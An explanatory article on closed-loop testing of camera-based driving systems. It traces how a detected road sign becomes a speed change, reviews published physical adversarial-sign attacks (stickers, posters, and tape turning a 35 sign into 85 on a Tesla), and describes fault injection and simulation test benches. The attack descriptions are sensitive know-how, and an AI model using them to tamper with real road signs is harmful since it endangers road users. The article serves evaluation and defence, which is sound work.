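# Closed-loop safety evaluation of vehicles that drive by camera: how perception errors change speed and braking

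## How a road sign becomes a change of speed

Many cars read road signs with a camera behind the windscreen and use the result to warn the driver or set the speed. Closed-loop safety evaluation tests such a vehicle as a whole. Engineers connect the software that interprets the camera images to the software that controls the throttle and brakes, let the vehicle drive on a track or in a simulator, and record whether it keeps to the limit and stops where it should. The older and cheaper method is to count how often the image software labels objects correctly in a set of pictures. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same car, because several more pieces of software process the label before the car changes speed.

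### From camera frame to pedal

A car approaches a 50 km/h speed limit sign. Its camera produces a stream of still images, or frames. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses 20 frames a second, as do the calculations below. Each frame goes to the detector, a neural network that draws boxes around the objects it finds and gives each box a label and a confidence score. The software discards any box whose score is below a threshold. Lowering the threshold keeps more real signs but also more false detections.

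Detection depends heavily on distance, because a distant sign covers few pixels. For a simple camera, the width of the sign in the image is s = f·L/D, where f is the focal length of the lens, L the sign's real width and D its distance, so the image doubles in width each time the distance halves. Wang and colleagues filmed an ordinary stop sign from 45 m down to 4 m on a sunny day and ran the footage through four detectors. YOLO v2, an older, fast network, never found the sign beyond 20 m, but found it in 31% of frames between 15 and 20 m and in every frame closer than 10 m. Its successor, YOLO v5, began to detect the sign at 40 m and found it in nearly every frame by 25 m. Faster R-CNN, a slower design, found it in every frame, starting at 45 m.

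A detector can find an object in one frame and miss it in the next, so a tracker links detections across frames. A common kind uses a Kalman filter, which predicts where the object's box will appear in the next frame and then corrects the prediction with the new detection. The tracker confirms an object after a set number of consecutive hits and drops it after a set number of consecutive misses. Wang and colleagues took these numbers from existing systems. Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, uses four hits and six misses, and the open-source Autoware.AI uses three and five. One research design allowed 40 misses, which is two seconds without a detection at 20 frames a second.

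A speed limit still applies long after the sign has left the camera's view, so the car also has to store it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that the production cars they tested displayed a new limit only after passing the sign, and that most of the cars kept a detected sign in memory until then. Many systems also use a map with stored speed limits. The *Speed Assist* page of Tesla's owner's manual lists unreadable signs and outdated map entries among the causes of a wrong limit, and the car may show no limit when the software cannot determine it reliably.

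In *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) tested how much the later stages depend on this memory. They trained a planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, with an extra input that holds the sign currently in force and its posted value. The planner complied with speed signs in 98.8% of test runs. When they deleted the signs' identity from that input and from the list of nearby objects, compliance fell to 18.8%.

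From the stored limit the planner derives a target speed (from a stop sign, a stopping point). The longitudinal controller then has to make the car's actual speed match. The standard tool is the PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

Here e is the target speed minus the actual speed, u is the acceleration the controller outputs, and the three K's are constants that engineers tune. The first term responds to the current speed gap, the second grows while a gap persists, as it does on a long hill, and the third responds to how fast the gap is changing, which damps overshoot. The research toolkit CommonRoad computes this sum to follow a planned speed profile.

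Real controllers also limit the formula's output. OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance program from Comma.ai, subtracts actual from planned speed, runs the PID step on the difference, adds the planned acceleration, and clips the result to a permitted range (*Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.longcontrol*). *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenPilot's firmware also blocks commands above 2 m/s² of acceleration or 3.5 m/s² of braking. In Autoware, the successor of Autoware.AI, a gate filters out abnormal commands and an adapter converts the requested acceleration into pedal positions for the vehicle. According to Autoware's *Control component design*, the software cannot fully compensate for the delay of engine and brakes, especially when the speed changes suddenly.

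The car speeds up or slows down, the camera takes its next frame from a slightly different place, and the chain runs again.

### Who acts on the result

The same reading of a road sign can trigger a chime or a pedal movement. The engineering body SAE International sorts vehicles into six levels, from no automation (Level 0) to full automation (Level 5), in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The distinction that matters here is between Levels 2 and 3. According to SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014), a human does at least part of the driving up to Level 2, and from Level 3 the system does all of it while engaged. For the lower levels, the chart in SAE Update (2022) reads, "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged".

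The mildest form of driver assistance only informs the driver, who decides what to do. Tesla's Speed Assist enlarges the sign on the screen or sounds a chime when the car exceeds the limit. Other systems cap the speed. Chevrolet's *How to use Speed Limit Assist* describes a top speed, adjusted to the camera's reading, that the car will not exceed even if the driver keeps pressing the accelerator. Both are forms of intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which European Union law now requires in new cars.

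Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead, and in some cars the sign reader changes the set speed automatically. According to Ford's *What is Speed Sign Recognition*, when the camera reads a 50 mph sign, the set speed becomes 50 mph unless the driver has chosen a margin above or below the limit. In Kia's system, the set speed follows later limits only if the driver has first set it equal to the current one (*Auto set speed change (if equipped with navigation)*). Tesla drivers can choose to have cruise control start at the detected limit, with an offset if wanted (*Traffic-Aware Cruise Control*), and while it is running they can touch the speed limit sign on the screen to adopt that limit (Tesla's Speed Assist page). Tesla's cruise control only warns about stop signs; braking for them requires a separate feature.

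In automated driving, the car changes speed based on its reading of a sign, without a person checking that reading first. A supervising driver can intervene, but how quickly is uncertain. Chen and colleagues assumed, based on transport guidelines, that a driver takes 2.5 seconds to react.

### Open loop, closed loop

An open-loop test runs the software on recorded data. Testers compare its output for each frame with the right answer, and the output does not affect the next frame. They can test both detectors and planners this way. For a planner, they measure how far its proposed path strays from the one a human drove. Smirnova and colleagues point out that such a test cannot reveal a broken traffic rule, since the planner never drives.

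In a closed-loop test, the commands move the vehicle, and the movement changes what the camera records next. Chen and colleagues built such a test by connecting OpenPilot to the driving simulator MetaDrive. Each run had 10,000 steps of about 10 milliseconds, or about 100 seconds of driving, so an early mistake could grow or die out over the rest of the run. Smirnova and colleagues' closed-loop benchmark leaves out perception. It gives the planners the correct signs directly and so tests only the chain from the sign memory onwards.

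Tests also differ in what they measure. Component-level tests measure the perception model's output, such as the share of frames in which it finds the sign. System-level tests measure the whole vehicle's behaviour, such as the violation rate, which is the share of runs in which the vehicle crosses a stop line without stopping. Wang and colleagues measured both for the same signs.

### Five kinds of perception error

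A *missed* sign is one the detector fails to find, or finds too rarely for the tracker to confirm. The car keeps following the old limit, which is harmless if the new limit is higher but means the car is speeding if it is lower. A *false* detection reports a sign that does not exist.

A sign is *misread* when the software locates it correctly but gets its meaning wrong. The effect depends on which meanings it confuses. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) describes two confusions that image classifiers often make. Reading a 20 limit as 70 could send the car far above a safe speed, while mistaking a school crossing for a cycle crossing still produces a warning to take care. A score that counts each as one error doesn't reflect this difference in risk.

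A *misplaced* sign is real and correctly read but applies to another road or lane. Tesla warns owners of a similar error with maps. The software can place the car on a motorway when it is on a surface street alongside, or the reverse, and show the wrong road's speed limit.

A *late* detection is correct but comes when the car can no longer respond properly. For speed limits, lateness is a matter of degree. A car that enters a 50 km/h zone at 80 km/h and starts to slow only at the sign, at a gentle 2 m/s², drives the first 75 m of the zone too fast. For a stop sign, the car's stopping distance sets a hard cut-off.

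### Stopping distance and the supply of frames

A vehicle at speed v that waits a time t before braking, and then brakes at a constant rate a, needs a distance of

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

The first part grows in proportion to speed and the second with its square. Wang and colleagues used two braking rates, 3.4 m/s² for a safe stop and 6.0 m/s² for the hardest the vehicle can manage. For the speeds at which they tested, the formula gives:

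| Speed | Braking at 6.0 m/s² | Braking at 3.4 m/s² | Covered in a 2.5 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m | 28 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m | 34 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m | 39 m |

At each of these speeds, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react travels farther before braking than while braking, even at the lower deceleration.

The distance also determines how many frames of the sign the camera records. Between distances D₁ and D₂ from the sign, a camera taking η frames a second records N = η·(D₁ − D₂)/v frames, where v is the car's speed. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s) and 20 frames a second, the car moves 0.67 m between frames, so the camera records about 30 frames between 40 and 20 m, 15 between 20 and 10 m, and seven between 10 and 5 m. Most of the frames therefore show the sign when it is small and hard to read. Wang and colleagues derived a general rule that the number of frames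 showing the sign at a given size in pixels is inversely proportional to the square of that size.

A car travelling at 30 mph needs at least 15 m to stop at the sign, even with its hardest braking, so any detection closer than that comes too late. The critical range extends from 15 m out to the farthest distance at which the detector can find the sign, and detection within this range determines whether the car can respond in time. YOLO v5 began to detect the sign at 40 m, which gives it about 37 frames in the critical range. YOLO v2 has seven frames and finds the sign in fewer than a third of them. To brake at the gentler rate, the car must begin at 26 m, which leaves YOLO v5 about 20 frames and YOLO v2 none.

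### A 50 km/h sign read as 80

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when its software misreads a 50 km/h sign as 80 km/h (22.2 m/s). The target speed jumps by 8.3 m/s. If the planner and controller limit acceleration to 1.5 m/s², the car takes 8.3/1.5, or about 5.6 seconds, to reach 80 km/h. At an average speed of 18.1 m/s, it covers about 100 m in that time.

| Time since the sign | Speed | Distance travelled | Braking distance at 6.0 m/s² | At 3.4 m/s² |
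|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50 km/h | 0 m | 16 m | 28 m |
| 1 s | 55 km/h | 15 m | 20 m | 35 m |
| 2 s | 61 km/h | 31 m | 24 m | 42 m |
| 4 s | 72 km/h | 68 m | 33 m | 58 m |
| 5.6 s | 80 km/h | 100 m | 41 m | 73 m |

Increasing the speed from 50 to 80 km/h, a rise of 60%, makes the braking distance about two and a half times as long. A car braking at 6.0 m/s² from 50 km/h just stops in front of an obstacle 16 m ahead. With the same braking from 80 km/h, it would still be going 62 km/h when it reached the obstacle.

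An acceleration of 1.5 m/s² is brisk for cruise control. OpenPilot caps cruising acceleration at 1.2 m/s² when the car travels at 10 m/s and at 0.8 m/s² when it travels at 25 m/s, with intermediate caps at speeds between those, according to *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.longitudinal_planner*. Under those caps, accelerating from 50 to 80 km/h takes about 8.5 seconds and 155 m. Because of such limits, a larger misreading mostly makes the car accelerate for longer, with much less effect on how hard it accelerates. An error lasting half a second therefore barely changes the car's speed, but one that stays in the sign memory until the next sign has its full effect unless the driver steps in.

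The label a camera assigns to a road sign can directly determine the car's target speed. The Register (2020) reported tests by the security firm McAfee on older Teslas with a Mobileye camera, in which tape on a 35 mph sign led the camera to read 85. The camera did not misread the sign on every pass, but whenever it did, cruise control adopted the wrong target speed.

If the software instead reads the 50 as 20, the speed difference is again 8.3 m/s, but the car now brakes, and braking limits are looser than acceleration limits. At the 3.5 m/s² that OpenPilot's firmware allows, the car slows to 20 km/h in 2.4 seconds and 23 m, and drivers behind have no reason to expect it. A driver following at 50 km/h who reacts after 2.5 seconds is by then 11 m closer to the car, and gets another 6 m closer while braking at 6.0 m/s² to match its speed. Anyone who was following at less than about 17 m, or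 1.2 seconds, hits the car in front. In the forum thread *Switched from Intelligent Adaptive Cruise to Adaptive Cruise… SO much better!*, the owner of a 2020 Ford Explorer complained of a milder, everyday form of this problem. The car kept reading the wrong signs and braking abruptly in traffic until the owner switched to the plainer cruise control. This is one person's account, but it shows why designers cannot assume that the lower of two candidate limits is always safe.

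### Requiring several frames to agree

Software usually guards against stray misreadings with a confirmation rule, which accepts a value only after several frames agree on it. Suppose the rule requires four identical readings in a row, and the detector produces 50, 50, 80, 50, 50, 50, 50. Without the rule, the third frame would briefly raise the target speed to 80. With the rule, the software never accepts the lone 80, but that reading interrupts the run of correct ones, so the software confirms the 50 at the seventh frame instead of the fourth. The three-frame delay lasts 0.15 seconds, or 2 m of road at 50 km/h. A looser rule, requiring four of the last five readings to agree, would have confirmed the sign at the fifth frame.

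Requiring several correct readings in a row adds little delay only while the detector works well. If it reads the sign correctly in a share r of frames, and frames are independent, the average wait for k correct readings in a row is (1 − r^k)/((1 − r)·r^k) frames. For k = 4 and r = 90%, that is about five frames. At 50% it is 30 frames, or 21 m at 50 km/h. At 30% it is 175 frames and more than 120 m, by which time the car has long passed the sign. The rule can therefore turn most detections into misses in fog, even if it adds almost no delay on a clear day.

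*Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) describes a test of a system that reads speed limits in road works, using 35 minutes of driving past 39 signs. The system, which combined several frames in a tracking window, found 21 of the signs and missed 18, a recall of 53.85%. It never confused one limit with another and raised only one false alarm, for a precision of 95.45%. The paper attributes the misses to unstable predictions in night-time rain and heavy fog. Because road works repeat their signs, the system could still detect a limit after missing it once, and in nine of the ten clips it detected a limit at its first or second appearance. Repetition does not help where a limit is posted on a single sign, such as at the edge of a village.

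The arithmetic also assumes that errors are independent from frame to frame. If a detector misreads one frame in twenty at random, the probability of four misreadings in a row is about six in a million. But mud, a bent plate or tape on the digits stays in place between frames, so a detector that has misread three frames is likely to misread the fourth in the same way. The confirmation rule then passes on the wrong value.

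## Printed signs that fool a detector, 2017 to 2022

From 2017, researchers designed stickers and printed signs to fool a camera-based detector in frame after frame, and most of them assumed that a sign that fools the model also endangers the car. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) justifies its choice of stop signs by saying that a practical attack on one "can cause autonomous driving cars to malfunction". Nearly all the tests at the time measured only the model's output. An exception was McAfee's 2020 test of older Teslas, in which a misread sign changed the car's speed.

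### Patterns and scores

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern designed to make a perception model err. A computer makes one by repeatedly adjusting a pattern and keeping the changes that push the model towards the wrong answer. A pattern tuned to a single photograph tends to stop working when the camera moves, so researchers tune it on many simulated views at once, with different sizes, angles and brightness. They usually need access to the model's inner workings for this, but a pattern tuned on one model sometimes fools another, which is how researchers could attack production cars whose software they had never seen.

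A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real sign, and an appearing attack makes it report a sign that is not there. Other attacks change the label the detector assigns to a sign, for example from a speed limit of 40 to 60.

To score an attack, researchers film the printed sign, usually while approaching it, and run the film through the model. *Seeing isn't Believing* defines the attack success rate as

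success rate = (frames in which the attack worked / all frames in the video) × 100%

In the attack success rate, a frame taken 25 m from the sign counts as much as one taken at 2 m, so the rate is an average over whatever distances the film covers. The denominator also differs between some papers. If a detector finds an altered sign in 50 of 100 frames and mislabels it in 45, the attack success rate is 45% over all frames but 90% over the frames with a detection.

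### From classifiers to detectors

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) introduced an attack called Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. It targeted a classifier, which labels a picture of one object and, unlike a detector, does not have to find the object first. With black and white stickers on a real stop sign, the classifier labeled it "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 camera positions in the stationary test, between 5 and 40 feet away. The researchers then mounted a phone on a car, began filming about 250 feet (76 m) from the sign and drove towards it at up to 20 mph. They cropped every tenth frame to the sign by hand, and the classifier labeled 84.8% of these pictures "Speed Limit 45". They expected a car to take a vote over several frames before acting, and argued that an attack with high scores in both tests would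 probably work on cars in ordinary conditions.

A car has to detect signs in uncropped camera images. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) printed their own altered stop signs and simulated a car driving past them. The signs did not fool a detector, probably because the distance kept changing. A follow-up, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), reported the same result using data from Eykholt and colleagues.

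The word "currently" was prudent. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, extended RP2 to hiding attacks on detectors. They tuned a full-size poster and a pair of stickers on YOLO v2, filmed both, and ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN. The detectors missed the stop sign in these shares of frames:

| Attack and setting | YOLO v2 | Faster R-CNN |
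|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Poster, outdoors | 72.5% | 40.2% |
| Stickers, indoors | 85.0% | 58.9% |
| Stickers, outdoors | 63.5% | 18.9% |

The 63.5% is 146 frames out of 230. Filming began 30 feet (9 m) from the sign and ended when the sign left the picture. A car braking at 6.0 m/s² can stop within 9 m only if it is going slower than about 23 mph, so all 230 frames were filmed too close to the sign for a faster car to stop in time. The camera also moved slowly. A car travelling at 30 mph and recording 20 frames a second would capture about 14 frames over the same distance.

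The average may understate how well the attack worked. YOLO v2 detected the stickered sign very often once part of it had left the picture, when a car would be almost level with it, so the stickers probably worked in more than 63.5% of the earlier frames. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledged that they had attacked the detector in isolation, and called the effect on a full control pipeline an open question. They suggested that a real system would follow the majority of frames, and the detector had missed the sign in most of them. But a tracker like Apollo's confirms an object after four detections in a row, even if the detector misses it in most frames.

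### Drive-by tests with automatic detection

In *Rogue Signs* (2018), Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues replaced the hand-cropping with software. A simple detector looked for circles in each frame and passed them to a classifier. The researchers attacked this system with altered traffic signs, altered company logos and custom signs that started out as blank discs. They fixed 30-inch posters to a pole and drove towards them at about 10 mph from about 80 feet (24 m), with a camera behind the windscreen. The software processed one frame in five. Among the frames in which it detected the poster, it gave the attacker's label to 95.74% for the altered traffic signs, 95.24% for the custom signs and 56.60% for the logos. The full paper, *DARTS* (2018), gives averages over three runs of 92.82%, 96.51% and 52.50% respectively.

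These percentages leave out every frame without a detection. For a logo or a custom sign, the attack failed in those frames. The introduction to *Rogue Signs* defines the rate over all frames, which would give a lower figure if the detector missed the sign in any frame.

The samples were also small. The approach to a sign lasts about 5.5 seconds at 10 mph, which gives about 33 processed frames from video at 30 frames a second. At 30 mph it would give 11. The researchers printed only two signs of each kind, chosen because they had done well in simulation. *DARTS* warns of consequences from a fatal accident to large-scale disruption of transport, but other sensors and satellite positioning, which might contradict a false sign, are left to future work.

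### Sign readers in production cars

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues tested the speed-sign reader of a production car without access to its software. They first showed about 1,500 candidate signs on a television screen to a stand-in classifier. About 100 signs fooled it from more than 90% of the camera positions at which it read the plain sign correctly, and they printed a selection of these. They then drove past the printed signs at 30 to 70 km/h on a test track in the Negev desert and recorded the reader's output from the car's internal data network.

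About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those did so on almost every lap. This result is more informative about a car than the share of frames in which a detector is fooled, because the car's output comes after whatever tracking and confirmation the supplier built in. It also shows how far a success rate measured on a detector alone can fall when the signs are tested on a vehicle, although some of the drop must come from testing a different model.

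The sign reader sometimes showed the correct limit, sometimes the attacker's limit and sometimes nothing. Unexpectedly, it also sometimes froze for about a minute. Morgulis and colleagues counted a freeze as a success for the attack and no reaction as a failure, because they considered ignoring a tampered sign a valid defence. For speed control, though, ignoring the sign amounts to missing it. They did not test whether the readings changed the car's speed.

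Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested attacks on YOLO v5 using more than 100,000 filmed frames, grouped by distance, angle and light. Most of the attacks altered a 40 km/h sign. In a drive at 20 to 30 km/h, starting 30 m away, the hiding attack worked in 96.48% of frames. The attack that changed the label from 40 to 60 worked in 92.87%, the one that changed it to any wrong label in 90.48%, and an appearing attack in 60.48%.

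The results for separate distances are more useful than these averages, which don't show at what distance a car would begin to misread the sign. On a sunny day, with the sign mounted 1.5 m high, the change from 40 to 60 worked in 54% of frames between 20 and 25 m and in only 3% between 25 and 30 m. With the sign at 5.5 m, it worked in 96% and 57% of frames at those distances, but the attack became much less effective within 10 m.

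Jia and colleagues also drove one car, an unnamed 2021 model that displays a speed limit only after passing the sign. It displayed 40 after a plain sign, but not after a sign with the hiding attack or one with the attack meant to produce any wrong label. Jia and colleagues counted both attacks as successes and called the result life-threatening. If the display stayed blank, Morgulis and colleagues would have counted the same outcome as a failure. The evidence came only from the display of one car model. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested more production cars in 2024.

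### The Tesla that accelerated towards 85

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes 18 months of work that began by reproducing published attacks on stop signs. Cars did not yet brake for stop signs, so the researchers switched to speed limit signs. They tested a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, both with Mobileye's EyeQ3 camera. Specially designed stickers made the camera read a 35 mph sign as 85. The researchers then simplified the stickers to a 2-inch strip of black tape that lengthened the middle bar of the 3, and the camera still read 85.

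The driver had to double-tap the cruise control lever to make the misread 85 mph the set speed. The car then accelerated towards 85 mph, and the tester braked well before it got there. McAfee found that this seemed to happen only with the double tap, and only on the first implementation of the cruise control.

Press coverage differed on these conditions. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) incorrectly reported that both cars "sped up 50 miles per hour". *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020) explained that the trick depended on when the driver switched the function on. At an acceleration of 1.5 m/s², going from 35 to 85 mph would take about 15 seconds and 400 m. A driver who reacted after 2.5 seconds would start braking at about 43 mph, if they immediately noticed the acceleration or the number on the display.

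McAfee informed Tesla and Mobileye in the autumn of 2019, but neither announced plans to fix the existing system. Mobileye told McAfee that newer versions of the camera dealt with such signs, and in a very limited test the tape did not fool a 2020 car with the latest version. Beene and MIT Technology Review report that Mobileye told reporters the altered sign could fool a human too, and that it had designed the camera to assist a driver. It added that autonomous cars would also rely on other sources, such as crowd-sourced maps. Tesla did not answer reporters' questions, but it had acknowledged the findings and said that it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware.

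Mobileye's comparison with a human is partly fair, since the tape does make the 3 look more like an 8. But a person who misread the sign would probably doubt an 85 mph limit on a 35 mph road, and the cruise control evidently didn't check whether the limit was plausible. McAfee called the work "highly academic" and did not consider it a serious risk to motorists.

### Two attacks with the same score

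Wang and colleagues tested stop-sign attacks in a driving loop in 2023, but simple arithmetic is enough to show that the share of frames in which an attack fools the detector cannot settle whether a car stops. Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph, its camera records 20 frames a second, and its detector can find the sign from 40 m. At constant speed, the camera records about 60 frames over that distance. If two hiding attacks each fool the detector in 38 of those frames, both have a success rate of 63%.

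One attack works only at long range, hiding the sign until the car is 14.5 m away. From then on, the detector finds the sign in every frame, but the car still crosses the line because it needs 15 m to stop even with its hardest braking.

The other attack works only at close range. The detector finds the sign in the first 22 frames, the tracker confirms it after four, and the car begins to brake gently 26 m from the line. From about 25 m the detector misses the sign. Apollo's tracker would drop it after six misses, or 0.3 seconds. A tracker that allows 40 misses would keep it for two seconds, until the car is 6 m from the line and still doing 14 mph. Once the tracker drops the sign, the car may speed up again if nothing else in the software has stored it. The attack fails, and the car stops, if the software keeps a record of the sign until the car has passed it.

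A film shot at constant speed would give the wrong result in this second case, because it contains only 38 fooled frames and the tracker's limit is 40. A braking car takes almost four seconds to cover the last 25 m, so its camera records about twice as many fooled frames, enough to reach the limit.

A driver at the wheel could still brake, but might not realise in time that the car will not. If the driver waits to see whether the car starts its gentle braking at 26 m, less than two seconds remain before the car reaches the line, which is shorter than a reaction time of 2.5 seconds.

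## How a detector and a controller are coupled in a test

A tester can tell apart two attacks with the same score by running both in a closed loop. Doing this with a real car requires a closed track and many repetitions, so most researchers use a simulator. From 2017, they ran the real detector on computer-generated images. By 2019, they were also manually falsifying the output of the perception software, and in 2020 researchers proposed replacing the detector with a statistical model of its errors.

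### The real detector on rendered images

CARLA (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) is an open-source simulator of city driving built on a game engine. A server program draws the street as the car's camera would see it and sends the image to a client program, which runs the driving software. The client sends back steering, throttle and brake commands, the server moves the car, and the next image shows the street from the new position.

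One of the three driving systems tested had a neural network that sorted the pixels of each image into categories such as road and moving object, a rule-based planner, and a PID controller with a target speed of 20 km/h. This system could not obey speed limit signs because its network had no category for signs. The tests allowed all three systems to ignore speed limits and red lights. But the CARLA simulator reports the car's speed, the limit at its current position and any collisions, which is most of what a tester needs to score a system that reads speed limit signs.

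CARLA can also supply perfect perception as an image with every pixel correctly labelled. If the car still drives badly with this input, the cause is the planning or the control.

A simulated test that runs the real detector includes the detector's own errors, so testers do not have to specify them in advance. The detector may miss a sign for eight frames, report one that is not there or react to a printed patch. However, the test lacks a real camera and real light. CARLA's daylight, for instance, bleaches the colours of a patch, and Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) had to correct for this in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*. A detector trained on photographs may also perform better or worse on simulated images for reasons unrelated to the sign.

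The detector's computing time also matters. If the simulator pauses while the detector works, the test leaves out this delay, during which a real car keeps moving. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 m in a tenth of a second. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) imitated an overloaded computer by running the perception software at reduced rates, while the controller kept running 20 times a second using the latest available result.

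### Fault injection

In fault injection, an established method in computer engineering, testers deliberately corrupt a value inside a running system and watch whether the system recovers. *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car in CARLA. The tool can alter camera images, flip bits in the hardware, add noise to the neural network's weights, or delay and drop messages between programs. Delaying the network's commands, for example by 30 frames (two seconds at the simulator's 15 frames a second), increased traffic violations per kilometre.

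For speed control, the most useful place to inject an error is the output of the perception software, which feeds the planner and controller. A tester can change a speed-limit reading from 50 to 80 for two seconds, starting 30 m before the sign, and see what the car does. Chen and colleagues specified their OpenPilot faults this way, by variable, size, trigger and duration.

The method is precise, requires few resources, and does not depend on the make of the detector because it does not use one. The tester therefore learns how the car responds to an error, but not how often the error occurs.

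In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) used fault injection to test a simulated car as it crossed a junction without traffic lights while five other cars drove along the cross street. They made 8,695 valid runs without injected errors and 9,661 with one of six errors: a missed car, a phantom car, a blind sector, a shift in direction, a shift in position, or a delay. The car crashed in about 1% of the runs without injected errors. The injected errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09 on average, and missed cars multiplied them by 5.2.

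These figures depended heavily on the scene. Shifting the perceived traffic 25° to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.23, but shifts to the left had no significant effect. When the error concerned the third car on the cross street, the odds fell to about a quarter of the baseline. Nascimento and colleagues attribute this to the layout, speeds and starting positions at this junction, so the multipliers may not hold at other junctions.

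### A statistical model in place of the detector

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed replacing the cameras, other sensors and detector with a perception error model. The simulator knows the true list of objects around the car, W. The model adds errors, E, and passes the result to the planner:

PEM(W) = W + E

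Perception errors can include missed, false and misread objects, as well as wrong values for properties such as an object's position or size. Piazzoni and colleagues bypassed the perception software in Apollo and gave the rest of the program a list of objects altered to contain such errors.

A Markov chain generated the missed detections. It switches at random between two states, "detected" and "missed", with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The tester sets the share of time the object is detected and the average time the chain stays in a state. Two models can therefore detect a car in the same share of frames, although one loses it for an instant at a time and the other for several seconds. When Apollo followed another car to a red light, the length of the longest gap in detection affected collisions much more than the share of frames with a detection.

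However, which errors to model depends on the scene. When a pedestrian was jaywalking, frequent, brief detection losses were dangerous because Apollo treated each new detection as a new person, could not estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. When a pedestrian was standing in the road, Apollo failed even when given the true list of objects, which exposed a weakness in its planning.

Piazzoni and colleagues had chosen the error rates in these models by hand. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) estimated them from data. They ran Apollo's perception software on 1,000 recorded scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore, and compared its output with the dataset's annotations. They divided the car's surroundings into zones by 30° sectors and 10 m rings, with four levels of visibility for each zone. For each combination of zone and visibility,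 they estimated how likely a detected object was to stay detected, how likely a missed object was to reappear, and the typical error in a detected object's position.

The test used one model for a front camera, one for lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) and one for all sensors together, with 500 runs per model in each of three scenes. The car came within 1 m of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2% of runs with the camera model and in none with the other two. The camera model put the pedestrian in the wrong place. Comparing detection rates would not have shown this error, because all three models detected the pedestrian about equally often.

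A perception error model runs much faster than a simulation that renders every image, but it contains only the errors its builders thought of. The 2023 model produces no false objects, since it applies errors only to objects that exist. The annotations in nuScenes are half a second apart, too far to show whether a detector missed three frames in a row or six. Piazzoni and colleagues acknowledge that properly validating a model built from real data would require physical tests.

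A model built from ordinary drives doesn't cover the effects of printed patches, so testers need new footage to measure them. Wang and colleagues therefore filmed attacked stop signs at each range of distances, then deleted the simulator's correct detections at the rates measured in that footage.

### A small test bench for speed limit signs

With a perception error model, a basic test of sign reading fits into about 20 lines of code. Suppose a car travels at 70 km/h towards a 50 km/h sign. The tester first films the sign from a car on the normal line of approach and runs the film through the detector. For each range of distances, the tester notes the share of frames in which the detector reads 50, another number, or nothing. These shares go into a table, with separate entries for the clean sign, the attacked sign, and the attacked sign with a defended detector. The program then runs as follows,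 with x as the car's position relative to the sign:

```
for run = 1 to N:
    seed the random numbers with run
    x = -60 m;  v = 70 km/h;  target = 70 km/h
    last = none;  count = 0;  accepted = none

    every 0.05 s until x = 300 m:
        if x < -5 m:
            reading = random draw from table[condition] at distance -x
            if reading is none:       count = 0
            else if reading = last:   count = count + 1
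            else:                     count = 1
            last = reading
            if count >= 4:            accepted = reading

        if x >= 0 and accepted is not none:
            target = accepted

        a = K * (target - v), kept between -2 and +1.5 m/s²
        v = v + a * 0.05 s
        x = x + v * 0.05 s
        record x, v, a
```

The confirmation rule requires four identical readings in a row, and the car adopts the accepted limit when it passes the sign. The controller uses only the proportional term of a PID controller, with the gain K set to 1 per second. The vehicle is modelled as a point mass, so it has no length, and the model leaves out engine delay and hills.

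At 70 km/h and 20 frames a second, the camera records about one frame per metre. The table below shows the share of frames in which the detector reads 50, using invented values. In all other frames, and beyond 30 m, it reads nothing. The last row follows from the confirmation rule.

| | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 50, at 30 to 20 m | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Reads 50, at 20 to 10 m | 95% | 10% | 70% |
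| Reads 50, at 10 to 5 m | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| Frames without a reading, 30 to 5 m | 22% | 78% | 40% |
| Runs in which the car never accepts the 50 | 0% | 89% | 11% |

The defence only about halves the number of failed frames, but it prevents most failed runs, because the car needs just four good readings in a row once per run. The clean detector fails in more than a fifth of the frames but in none of the runs.

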